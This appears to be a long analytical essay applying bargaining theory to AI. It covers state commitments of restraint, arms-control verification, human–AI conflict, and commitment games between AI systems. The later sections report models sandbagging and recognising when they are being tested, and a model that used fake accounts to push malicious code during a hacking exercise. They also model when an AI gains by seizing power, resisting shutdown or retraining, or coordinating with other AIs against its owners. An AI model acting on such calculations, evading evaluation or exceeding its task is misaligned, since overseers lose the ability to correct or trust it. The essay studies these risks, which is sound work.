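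Patell and Guest consider how the United States could credibly promise restraint, by which they mean not threatening its rivals' survival even if it had AI that would let it do so easily. They present restraint as being in the country's own interest, because a war with a strong rival would do it great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

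The United States could try to convince its rivals that it does not want to dominate them, or it could change its own situation so that dominating them would not benefit it or would not be possible. Evidence about its intentions is enough only if the rivals have misjudged those intentions. If the United States would gain by breaking its promise later, it can make the promise credible only by changing what it would gain or what it could do.

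### Why the penalty has to exceed the gain

Suppose again that A and B each hold half of a prize worth 10 over all years, and that a war now would leave each with 4. A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and promises not to use it. B gets 5 if A keeps the promise, 0 if A breaks it and takes the whole prize, and 4 if B attacks now.

In Patell and Guest's model, a promise of restraint holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Suppose the leading state, A, would gain 5 by breaking its promise to B. If A would also lose 3 in trade and alliances, it would still come out 2 ahead. B can foresee this, so it attacks. If A would lose 6 instead, it would end up 1 worse off, and B can safely wait.

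B learns nothing about A's character from such a penalty, because peaceful and aggressive governments both want to avoid a war and would make the promise. B can rely on the promise only because even an aggressive government would lose by breaking it.

A might instead spend money now to show its good faith. A peaceful government would pay up to 1, the amount it would lose in a war. An aggressive government would pay up to 6, because it would avoid the war and then take B's half of the prize. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that a peaceful one would, so B can't tell them apart by what they spend. In an ordinary crisis, a resolved state can prove its resolve by accepting a loss that a bluffer would refuse. Here that method fails because the aggressive government gains more from being trusted than the peaceful one does.

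Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When A pays | Example | Could it stop an aggressive A from breaking its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on making AI systems follow rules | No |
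| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Valuable assets held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

### How power changes the promise

Even a penalty that looks large today may be too small later. If AI made the economy ten times larger, B's half of the prize would be worth 50 to A, and a penalty of 6 would hardly matter. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Power can also shrink the penalty itself. A state that dominates the world needs allies less, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest do not think the penalty would fall to zero, because the United States would still lose its good reputation and the chance to outgrow its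 rivals peacefully, but they doubt that this would be enough.

A's intentions may change, which they call the type-shift problem. An election could bring in a more aggressive government, or the same leaders could become more ambitious once they had overwhelming power. Suppose the penalty would restrain A's present government but not an aggressive successor, and B sees a probability p of such a change. If B waits, it has a probability p of losing 5, whereas war would mean a certain loss of 1. B will wait only if 5p is no more than 1, so p must be 20% or less.

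The same calculation gives some reason for hope, because B does not need to be certain of A's restraint. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy its rivals. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50% chance that A would get it, B will wait even if it thinks A is 80% likely to use it, since the combined risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. If B expects to catch up, A's promise also needs to last only until then. Modest measures could therefore prevent a war with a rival that is only somewhat afraid, but they would do little to reassure one that felt sure of defeat.

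### Measures available now

AI companies already write model specifications, documents that set out how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that systems respect other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already accepted in the UN Charter. Training makes a system more likely to follow its specification but does not guarantee it, and the government could use a version without the rule. The government could make it harder to do so by holding a public process for any change, auditing any removal of the rule, and limiting who may use the altered models. These steps would add a small penalty for breaking the promise by making it slower and more embarrassing to break.

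Congress could also pass a law requiring the president to consult it before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The US Constitution already requires congressional approval for war, but presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without it. The law would need to be broader than a 2014 bill that covered only combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, because an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. It would also have to cover covert action, which a president can in some circumstances disclose to only eight members of Congress. Congress passed neither the 2014 bill nor two later ones that would have strengthened its role.

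The government could also let more members of Congress see its most secret weapons programmes, or appoint leaders with a record of restraint. New rules for AI weapons might backfire by suggesting to rivals that such weapons were close. Diplomatic assurances are weak evidence of restraint because a state can give them without meaning them. Regular talks are still useful because they provide fresh evidence about intentions that may have changed, and because the United States could learn whether its rivals felt reassured before those rivals decided to attack.

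*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China each formally promise not to attack the other's AI projects, but concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to remove every concern. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments pay more attention to actions than to words. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Handing over chips in small batches, for example, would meet this condition.

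### Removing the option altogether

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals, even if it later wanted to. The United States could build AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the US government asks.

No one can guarantee either at present. Users still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. A rule binding every successor could prevent this, but it might also stop people from correcting a system with bad goals. One proposal would build the limits into the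 chips, but its designers thought the technology could take several years to develop.

Escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable as a deposit, would need fewer technical advances. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay there indefinitely, so the United States would not become free to attack once a repayment date had passed. In the example above, the chips would have to be worth at least 5 to A, and more as AI enlarged the prize. The host would also have to be able to destroy them before the United States could retake them by force.

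Other proposals involve "active shields", weapons that cannot be used for a first strike, for example because they fire only after an enemy attack. Each side would have reason to feed such a weapon false information about whether an attack had happened. It would be easier to build a missile that switched itself off on entering a rival's airspace, because it would only need to detect its own location. Rivals would still have to be sure that weapons of this kind made up most of the American arsenal. Nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised use by individuals, but these do not restrain the government that owns the weapons.

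The United States could also arrange for some of its own military data centres to shut down automatically if it struck first. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. An automatic penalty would give the government no time to change its mind, but a false alarm could disarm a country that had kept its promise.

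Patell and Guest call escrow, shields and automatic penalties speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. The measures that a government could adopt soon carry small penalties, and nobody has yet built those whose penalties might be large enough to restrain a state with a decisive advantage. This makes it attractive to agree on limits for both sides before anyone has such an advantage.

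### How much inspection is enough?

If both states agree not to build a decisive AI system, neither has to trust the other with overwhelming power, but each needs to know that the other is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to such agreements is the inspection they require. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own country win a war.

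A simplified version of their model shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose A and B each get 5 as long as they keep the agreement. If A builds the system secretly, it gets everything, worth 10. If B catches it in time, they fight and A gets 4. Let q be the chance that B catches A. A will comply if

5 ≥ 4q + 10(1 − q),

so q must be at least 5/6, or about 83%. If successful cheating would bring A only 6, a 50% chance would be enough. The more decisive the forbidden technology is, the more thorough the inspections have to be.

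But inspectors who visit A's data centres and military bases may also learn how to attack them. B expects 5 from the agreement and 4 from a war that it has an even chance of winning. If the visits raised B's chance of winning above 60%, B would do better to attack. A will therefore refuse inspections that reveal this much. If B needs such inspections to reach an 83% chance of detection, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

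Coe and Vaynman found that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the parties in their model could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. They would respond to greater mistrust with closer inspection. This suggests that what inspectors would learn by accident is a bigger obstacle to an agreement on advanced AI than the temptation to cheat, even though that temptation is very large.

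Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never satisfied the outside world, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed the weakness of its forces, while France refused to rely on arms limits without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyards.

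### Is AI too hard to inspect?

Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some of it. To find out why, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies. They examined how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more if the uses look alike, and they will learn more secrets from inspecting it if the technology is widely used.

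Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But their visit reveals little about the country's army or navy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry. They raised no wider security concern, and they saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

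States almost never agreed to limit technologies such as drones, cyber weapons and space weapons, whose military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart and whose inspection could expose other military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Military and commercial AI systems may differ only in their code and training data, and a government that opened these to inspectors could reveal the workings of many of its other weapons. Nuclear inspectors mostly avoided this problem, but a similar inspection agency for AI would face it.

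In their essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI easy to recognise. Its members could run military systems on separate networks and special hardware, or put hidden digital marks in them. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. But Vaynman and Volpe say this could work only if the first state with AGI did not gain a massive advantage over its rivals, so the plan is most likely to succeed where the commitment problem is mild. It would also do little about a civilian company that built a superintelligence for business use.

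Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that states probably can't control AI in general, but think a project to build superintelligence is different. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Since nobody has built a superintelligence, no army or economy depends on one yet. A state could keep its military AI in other buildings, so inspectors would learn little about it.

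The dispute is largely about whether observers could tell such a project from ordinary business. Its size would be visible, but several American companies both sell AI services and openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A large commercial data centre could serve either purpose. States could instead limit every project above a certain size, whatever its purpose, but they would then give up some commercial benefits. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verifying restraint would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many smaller sites or with much less computing power.

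### How much trust would a ban need?

Katzke and Futerman also argue that even very imperfect verification could be enough, because a state would want to race only if it expected its rival to race. In their example game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the reading that fits their argument, a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If r is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10r and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), so a state will hold back if r is at least 1/9, or about 11%.

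This low figure depends on assuming that winning alone is worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman defend that assumption by arguing that a race could lead to war, that the winner could lose control of its superintelligence, and that even a controlled superintelligence could destroy democracy at home. A government that took these dangers less seriously would need more reassurance. If winning alone were worth 9, it would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If winning alone were worth more than 10, it would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, and only the threat of detection and punishment could stop it. The inspection example above required an 83% chance of detection because it assumed this kind of temptation.

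In another of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. For the United States to prefer holding back, an agreement would need verification good enough to cut the chance of China building one from 20% to below 10%.

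### Verification and diplomacy in 2026

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with an agreement on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. On-site inspection is the most developed method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. The same survey reports that the strictest audits, which combine short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

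Newer methods are designed to reveal less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is by measuring how quickly it answers a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. The paper suggests using such checks first to enforce export controls and later to monitor international agreements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would provide evidence of how its owner uses the chips. This would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but the method covers only declared data centres, so secret ones would have to be found by other means.

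Limits on chips would also leave researchers free to find better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how inspectors could check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of research. They could monitor the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas, and the few people who can advance the frontier. But AI is likely to take over much of this research, and tracking the leading scientists would then reveal less.

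Governments have agreed to much less than this. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November. They also agreed to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A treaty would still need a definition that inspectors could apply.

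The channel could help either government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. It does not limit what they build or let either side check the other's promises. A change of leaders could make further agreement easier or harder. Patell and Guest worry that a new government will abandon the old one's promises, but Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by political change at home can make arms control possible. New Books Network's summary of the book gives leadership transitions and social unrest as examples.

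## Do the same causes apply between humans and AI systems?

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems and argues that the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially severe.

His argument covers AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can reason strategically about what people will do, and that have roughly human-level power. People could control much weaker systems, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with people. In the model, a settlement with a much stronger system would still be possible, as with any decisive strategic advantage, but people would keep hardly anything.

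AI systems' goals might conflict with humans' because developers do not write the goals in directly. They reward behaviour in training, and the system may learn something other than what they meant. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of an AI trained to race a boat in a video game. It earned points for hitting balloons along the course, so it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same balloons repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, which puts even a system with harmless goals at odds with its owners.

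### Can "humanity" and "AI" each act as one party?

Goldstein describes how AI systems might come to act together. They could first go on strike against the companies that use them, then pool money, vote online and pay for their own police. They could also fight without a government, as rebels do in a civil war. Salib and Goldstein add that the first AGI might exist as millions of copies with identical goals, which could act as a single decision-maker. This is less plausible for systems that rival companies have trained for different purposes, though those systems might still be able to reach agreements with one another.

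Goldstein suggests building AI systems in very different ways to make it harder for them to combine against people. But systems too divided to fight together could not make a joint promise either, so people might reach a deal with some of them and find that others ignored it.

Humanity is even harder to treat as a single actor. Salib and Goldstein point out that, under current law, the company that owns an AI system decides whether to shut it down or retrain it. The company gets most of the benefit, but a system that fights back may attack anyone who might take the company's side. Suppose that replacing a system would earn its owner $1 billion, with a 1% chance of retaliation that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so people as a whole would lose. But if the owner bears only a hundredth of the damage, its expected loss is $100 million, so it goes ahead. The bargaining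 model assumes that whoever decides on war bears its whole cost, which is far from true here.

### Judging an AI system's strength

Goldstein gives many reasons why it would be hard to predict the winner of a war between humans and AI systems. Benchmark scores are as poor a guide to the odds in such a war as they are between states. The two sides might fight over data and networks instead of territory, biological weapons might have no effect on software, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. AI systems also sometimes behave unexpectedly outside the conditions of their training, and developers have little insight into how the systems arrive at their plans.

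Shared uncertainty about who would win does not rule out a settlement, because both sides can bargain over the same rough odds. Goldstein recognises this and explains why humans and AI systems might estimate the odds differently. They may analyse evidence in different ways, and either may bluff. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so put the human chance of winning at 100%. That would rule out a deal unless war was very costly or the AI system rated its own chances as low.

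Of these reasons, only bluffing fits a strictly rationalist account. Fearon counted different interpretations of the same facts as a limit on rationality, and overconfidence is another. Either could still cause a war, but neither supports Goldstein's claim that war might occur even if both sides played their best strategies.

Developers can test a system repeatedly, an advantage that rival governments lack, but this helps only if the system shows its full ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says that some models could deliberately underperform when prompted. AISI had no evidence at the time that models did so spontaneously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company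 believes. A system with such capabilities would be in the same position as Japan in 1904, because proving its strength would help its opponent counter it.

### Reading an AI system's aims

People also need to know what an AI system is trying to achieve, because that determines which settlements it would accept and keep. A hostile system has an incentive to describe itself as friendly, so asking it is not enough. Developers therefore watch how it behaves in tests, but a system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

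AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its aims and conduct, in 96% of cases, though it did not necessarily act on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined figures from Anthropic's own review of the model's internal workings. The review linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

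Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system is peaceful if a hostile system can recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a system is hostile. A peaceful system always passes their test, while a hostile one that does not recognise the test fails 90% of the time. If a hostile system never recognises tests, a pass lowers the estimate from 20% to about 2%. If it recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in all of those, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 19%.

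This is a worst case, and repeated testing could help. If a hostile system's lapses were independent, it would have about a 97% chance of failing at least one of 100 such tests. But the lapses may not be independent, because a system that recognises one test may recognise others like it.

Bad behaviour can also be hard to interpret. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and some safeguards were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

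Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the exercise to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A model's statements about right and wrong are therefore a poor guide to what it will do. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

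Developers can also use monitors, often other AI models, to read a system's reasoning and check its actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Current evidence therefore gives more reason to expect an information problem about an AI system's aims than about its strength.

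### When one side keeps growing

Goldstein expects AI systems to become stronger as developers use more data and computing power. The systems may also gain some abilities suddenly and help build their own successors. Humans would then be the declining side and, by the power-shift condition, might have reason to attack early. Sudden gains would be the most dangerous, though a sudden rise in a test score would not necessarily change the odds of victory as sharply.

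A state usually cannot stop a rival from growing without harming that rival, but people can decline to build stronger AI. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving themselves. This might be enough if humanity were a single actor, but each company or government has reason to keep building stronger AI as long as its competitors do.

An AI system can also be the declining side. Salib and Goldstein note that a company whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%. Suppose the system has a 0.2 chance of seizing a prize worth 1 a year, and would lose 0.1 a year by fighting. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting is worth a total of 1 to it. If its owner will replace it next year, the owner would have to give it the entire prize this year to match that. The system would have less reason to fight if it cared only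 about the near future, or if its successor would pursue the same goals.

Some concessions would themselves shift power, such as letting an AI system improve itself or letting people keep a working off-switch. Goldstein thinks compromise on these would be unusually difficult. Fearon's work on concessions suggests that self-improvement may be less of an obstacle than Goldstein thinks, because people could allow it in steps so small that each would only slightly change the odds of winning a conflict. An off-switch is harder to divide, since one that works only sometimes may be of little use.

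### Missing focal points

Goldstein also worries about how far a war would spread. A focal point is an option that stands out so clearly that people expect each other to choose it without discussing it. For example, if several people will win a prize only if they all choose the same positive number without talking, they tend to choose 1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that focal points such as coastlines, borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons help to keep wars limited by giving each side a place to stop. The United States and China, for example, fought each other in Korea without trying to conquer each other's territory.

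In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. So holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A focal point can provide that confidence, especially if each side can retaliate in kind against a violation. An army may spare enemy cities partly to protect its own.

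AI systems might have no cities, territory or civilians to protect, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating new focal points. People could publish a list that names, for each human city, the computing cluster they would destroy if AI systems attacked that city, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. They could also give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

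Humans and AI systems may share more focal points than Goldstein suggests. AI systems that have learned from human writing know about borders and the Geneva Conventions, and both sides would need power stations. A lack of focal points also need not make war more likely. If the payoffs in his example are shares of a prize worth 1, total war destroys 0.8 of it and limited war destroys 0.2, so the bargaining range is four times as wide when both sides expect total war. His argument therefore gives more reason to fear that a war would be very destructive than that one would start.

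### Would contracts and property keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more valuable. In their model of the current legal situation, people and AI systems each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. An "attack" is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining. Each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, so both attack. Threatening legal punishment would not help, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

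A legal right not to be deleted might not help much either. People could still make the system work for them, but they would have to leave it more than 1,000 to prevent a revolt while keeping more than 3,000 themselves. That is possible with 5,000 to share but not with 3,999. The system would also have to believe that people would continue to respect the right.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over certain harms, as corporations can. People might, for example, give a system computing power in exchange for a cure for cancer. Courts could enforce many small deals, and an attack would end the gains from all of them. This matters because no court could enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue.

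Suppose trade brings each side 300 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Each side would still do better to attack if it expected an attack, so it will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade were worth ten times as much, a probability of about 3% would be enough.

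Goldstein's own argument about power shifts gives a reason to doubt that trade would prevent conflict. A party that is growing quickly has little reason to keep a bargain it made when it was weaker. In this example, trade has to last at least 11 years to outweigh the 2,000 that either side could gain by attacking now. If people expect AI systems to stop needing them sooner than that, the prospect of trade may not deter either side from attacking. Paying AI systems in computing power could also make them stronger sooner.

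Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can do 100 units of research or 10 units of nursing in an hour, while a person can do 1 unit of either. The system gives up 10 units of research for each unit of nursing it does, while a person gives up only 1. Both gain if the system gives a person 5 units of research in exchange for a unit of nursing. This shows that trade is better than no contact, but not that it is better for the system than taking people's land and electricity to run more copies of itself.

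Salib and Goldstein also argue that AI systems with property would have something to lose, so courts could deter them from violence, fraud or gathering too much power. This answers part of the objection, but only while courts can enforce judgments against a system. Salib and Goldstein accept that extremely powerful systems may need nothing from people, and they intend their proposal for moderately powerful ones. Its value therefore depends on how long AI systems remain moderately powerful.

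### Trust or pre-empt

In Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an AI system chooses between staying under human control and seizing power, while people choose between trusting it and shutting it down first. The system earns 1 in each period that it runs. If it stays under human control, people shut it down for good with probability p in each period. If it seizes power, it pays a single cost C and is then safe. With a discount factor of γ per period, the two choices are worth

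Staying: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Seizing power: γ / (1 − γ) − C

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, staying is worth about 50 and seizing power is worth 99 − C, so the system gains by seizing power whenever C is below about 49. A very short-sighted system, with γ at 0.5, would never gain from it. People who know that a system would gain by seizing power will shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that stable peace is possible only if the system would lose by seizing power.

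This conclusion depends heavily on the risk of shutdown, as the table shows for γ = 0.99.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of staying | Seizing power pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | Never pays |

People could therefore remove the system's reason to fight by making shutdown very unlikely. But the system would have to believe them, and they would lose much of their protection against a hostile system.

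Saklakov also assumes that an attempt to seize power always succeeds. If an attempt costs 1 and failure means shutdown, a system that faces a 1% risk of shutdown should try only if its chance of success is above about 52%. The two sides in the model also cannot make each other offers. If people doubled what the system earned under their control, staying would be worth about 101 to it, compared with 98 from seizing power at a cost of 1. The model has only one AI system and one human authority, but Saklakov suspects that if there were several AI systems, just one that stood to gain from seizing power could start a wider conflict.

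The model also assumes that people know the system's incentives, but the evidence from testing gives little reason to expect this. If they don't know, they may shut down even a peaceful system. Suppose people gain 10 by trusting a peaceful system, lose 90 by trusting a hostile one, and gain 4 by shutting down either. They will shut a system down if they think it is more than 6% likely to be hostile. In the testing example, when a system that never recognises tests passes one, people's estimate that it is hostile falls to about 2%, so they trust it. If they think a hostile system would recognise nearly every test, their estimate stays at about 19%, and they will shut down even a peaceful system that has passed.

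## Could advanced AI systems settle their disputes with each other?

People struggle to read an AI system's aims, but two AI systems might be able to read each other's. One system could let another examine a copy of its code, or rewrite itself so that it could not break a promise. If both could do this perfectly, neither would have to guess the other's strength or worry that it would go back on a deal. This is the main reason to hope that very capable systems would avoid wasteful wars.

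In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) doubt that ability alone would be enough for AI systems to settle their disputes. They treat each system as an expected utility maximiser, which chooses whatever it expects to be best on average by its own standards. They count a conflict as costly if another outcome would have been better for every party, as a settlement is in the bargaining model.

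### Why rational systems might still fight

In this series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* sets out the causes of costly conflict. The table lists the four that matter most here.

| Cause | How it leads to conflict |
|---|---|
| Private information that a party cannot or will not disclose | One side gambles on the other's weakness and is sometimes wrong |
| Inability to commit | One side would later gain by breaking the deal |
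| Indivisible stakes and no way to randomise | No fixed division is acceptable, and the parties cannot use a lottery instead |
| Miscoordination | Each side expects the other to give way, and neither does |

Clifton adds miscoordination to Fearon's list. Fearon assumed that the parties would reach a settlement that wasted nothing whenever they could. Clifton assumes only that each party does what seems best given its beliefs, which may be wrong about what the other will do.

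He argues that the list is complete by asking what could prevent an efficient equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no party gains by changing only its own strategy, and an equilibrium is efficient if there is no other outcome that everyone would prefer. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues applies when the parties know everything about each other's strength and aims. If they can also make promises that depend on each other's promises and act on a shared lottery, an equilibrium exists for any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, these parties must be unable to commit in this way or unable to randomise together. If the parties do not know everything about each other, undisclosed private information is the other possible obstacle.

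The parties may also fail to reach an efficient equilibrium even when one exists. They may settle into a worse one, like two hunters who each chase a hare because each expects the other to, although both would do better hunting a stag together. They may also misjudge each other's strategies and make incompatible demands. A party might even refuse every deal because it fears that its rival punishes those who cooperate.

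Clifton calls this argument informal. The first half rests on a theorem, but he sorts the remaining cases by verbal reasoning, and he dismisses the hare hunters and the fear of punishment as implausible without proving that they cannot occur. The hare hunters may be more realistic than he thinks, at least for weaker systems. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a version of the stag hunt, and two regularly failed to choose the stag. Clifton's list also leaves out conflicts that at least one party does not consider costly, for example because it values harming its rival.

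### Tools for inspection and commitment

A system could let a rival examine copies of it until the rival was satisfied that it understood the system's commitments. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". This would address the problem of a rising power, because a system that grew stronger could not take back its rival's share if the successor controlled the resources behind that strength.

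Researchers study this question with games in which each side submits a program that can read the other's code. The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round between ordinary players, each side scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain cooperation even in a single round. If both sides submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both get 3. A side that submitted a different program would face defection and get at most 1.

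This program is fragile, because it would defect against one that behaved identically but had an extra space in its code. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent would do against it. Two such programs simulate each other, about 100 levels deep on average, until one simulation cooperates outright. Each level above then copies that answer, so both cooperate. A program that always defects would earn 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 against it, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

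### Disclosure on condition

These programs deal with the commitment problem, but the players have no private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lets each party also decide whether to disclose its private information, depending on the program the other party submits. The paper proves that any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium, provided it gives each party at least what it could expect if the others punished it for refusing to take part. Settlements that waste nothing can meet this condition.

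The theorem needs strong assumptions. The parties must start with the same beliefs about what secrets each might have. They must be able to prove that what they disclose is true, make binding commitments, and act on a shared random signal. Many wasteful outcomes also satisfy the theorem's conditions, so it shows only that such systems could make peace.

A longer version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), includes a war that ordinary disclosure cannot prevent. It builds on Slantchev and Tarar's model of uncertainty about strength. As before, B would win with probability 0.75 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If A thinks B is 60% likely to be strong, A makes the tough demand of 0.85, which gives it an average payoff of 0.43. A strong B rejects this demand and fights.

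B could prove its strength by admitting A's inspectors, but they would also learn about a secret military technology. In the formal model, the secret is which of two places is B's weak point. Suppose that if A strikes the right place, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.15, and that if A strikes the wrong place, A loses 0.10. A will not strike on a guess, since it would lose 0.025 on average, but it will strike once it knows where to aim.

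| What a strong B discloses | Result | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Everything, without conditions | A offers 0.65, then strikes the weak point | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Everything, but only to a program that binds A to a fair division and no strike | Peace | 0.25 | 0.75 |

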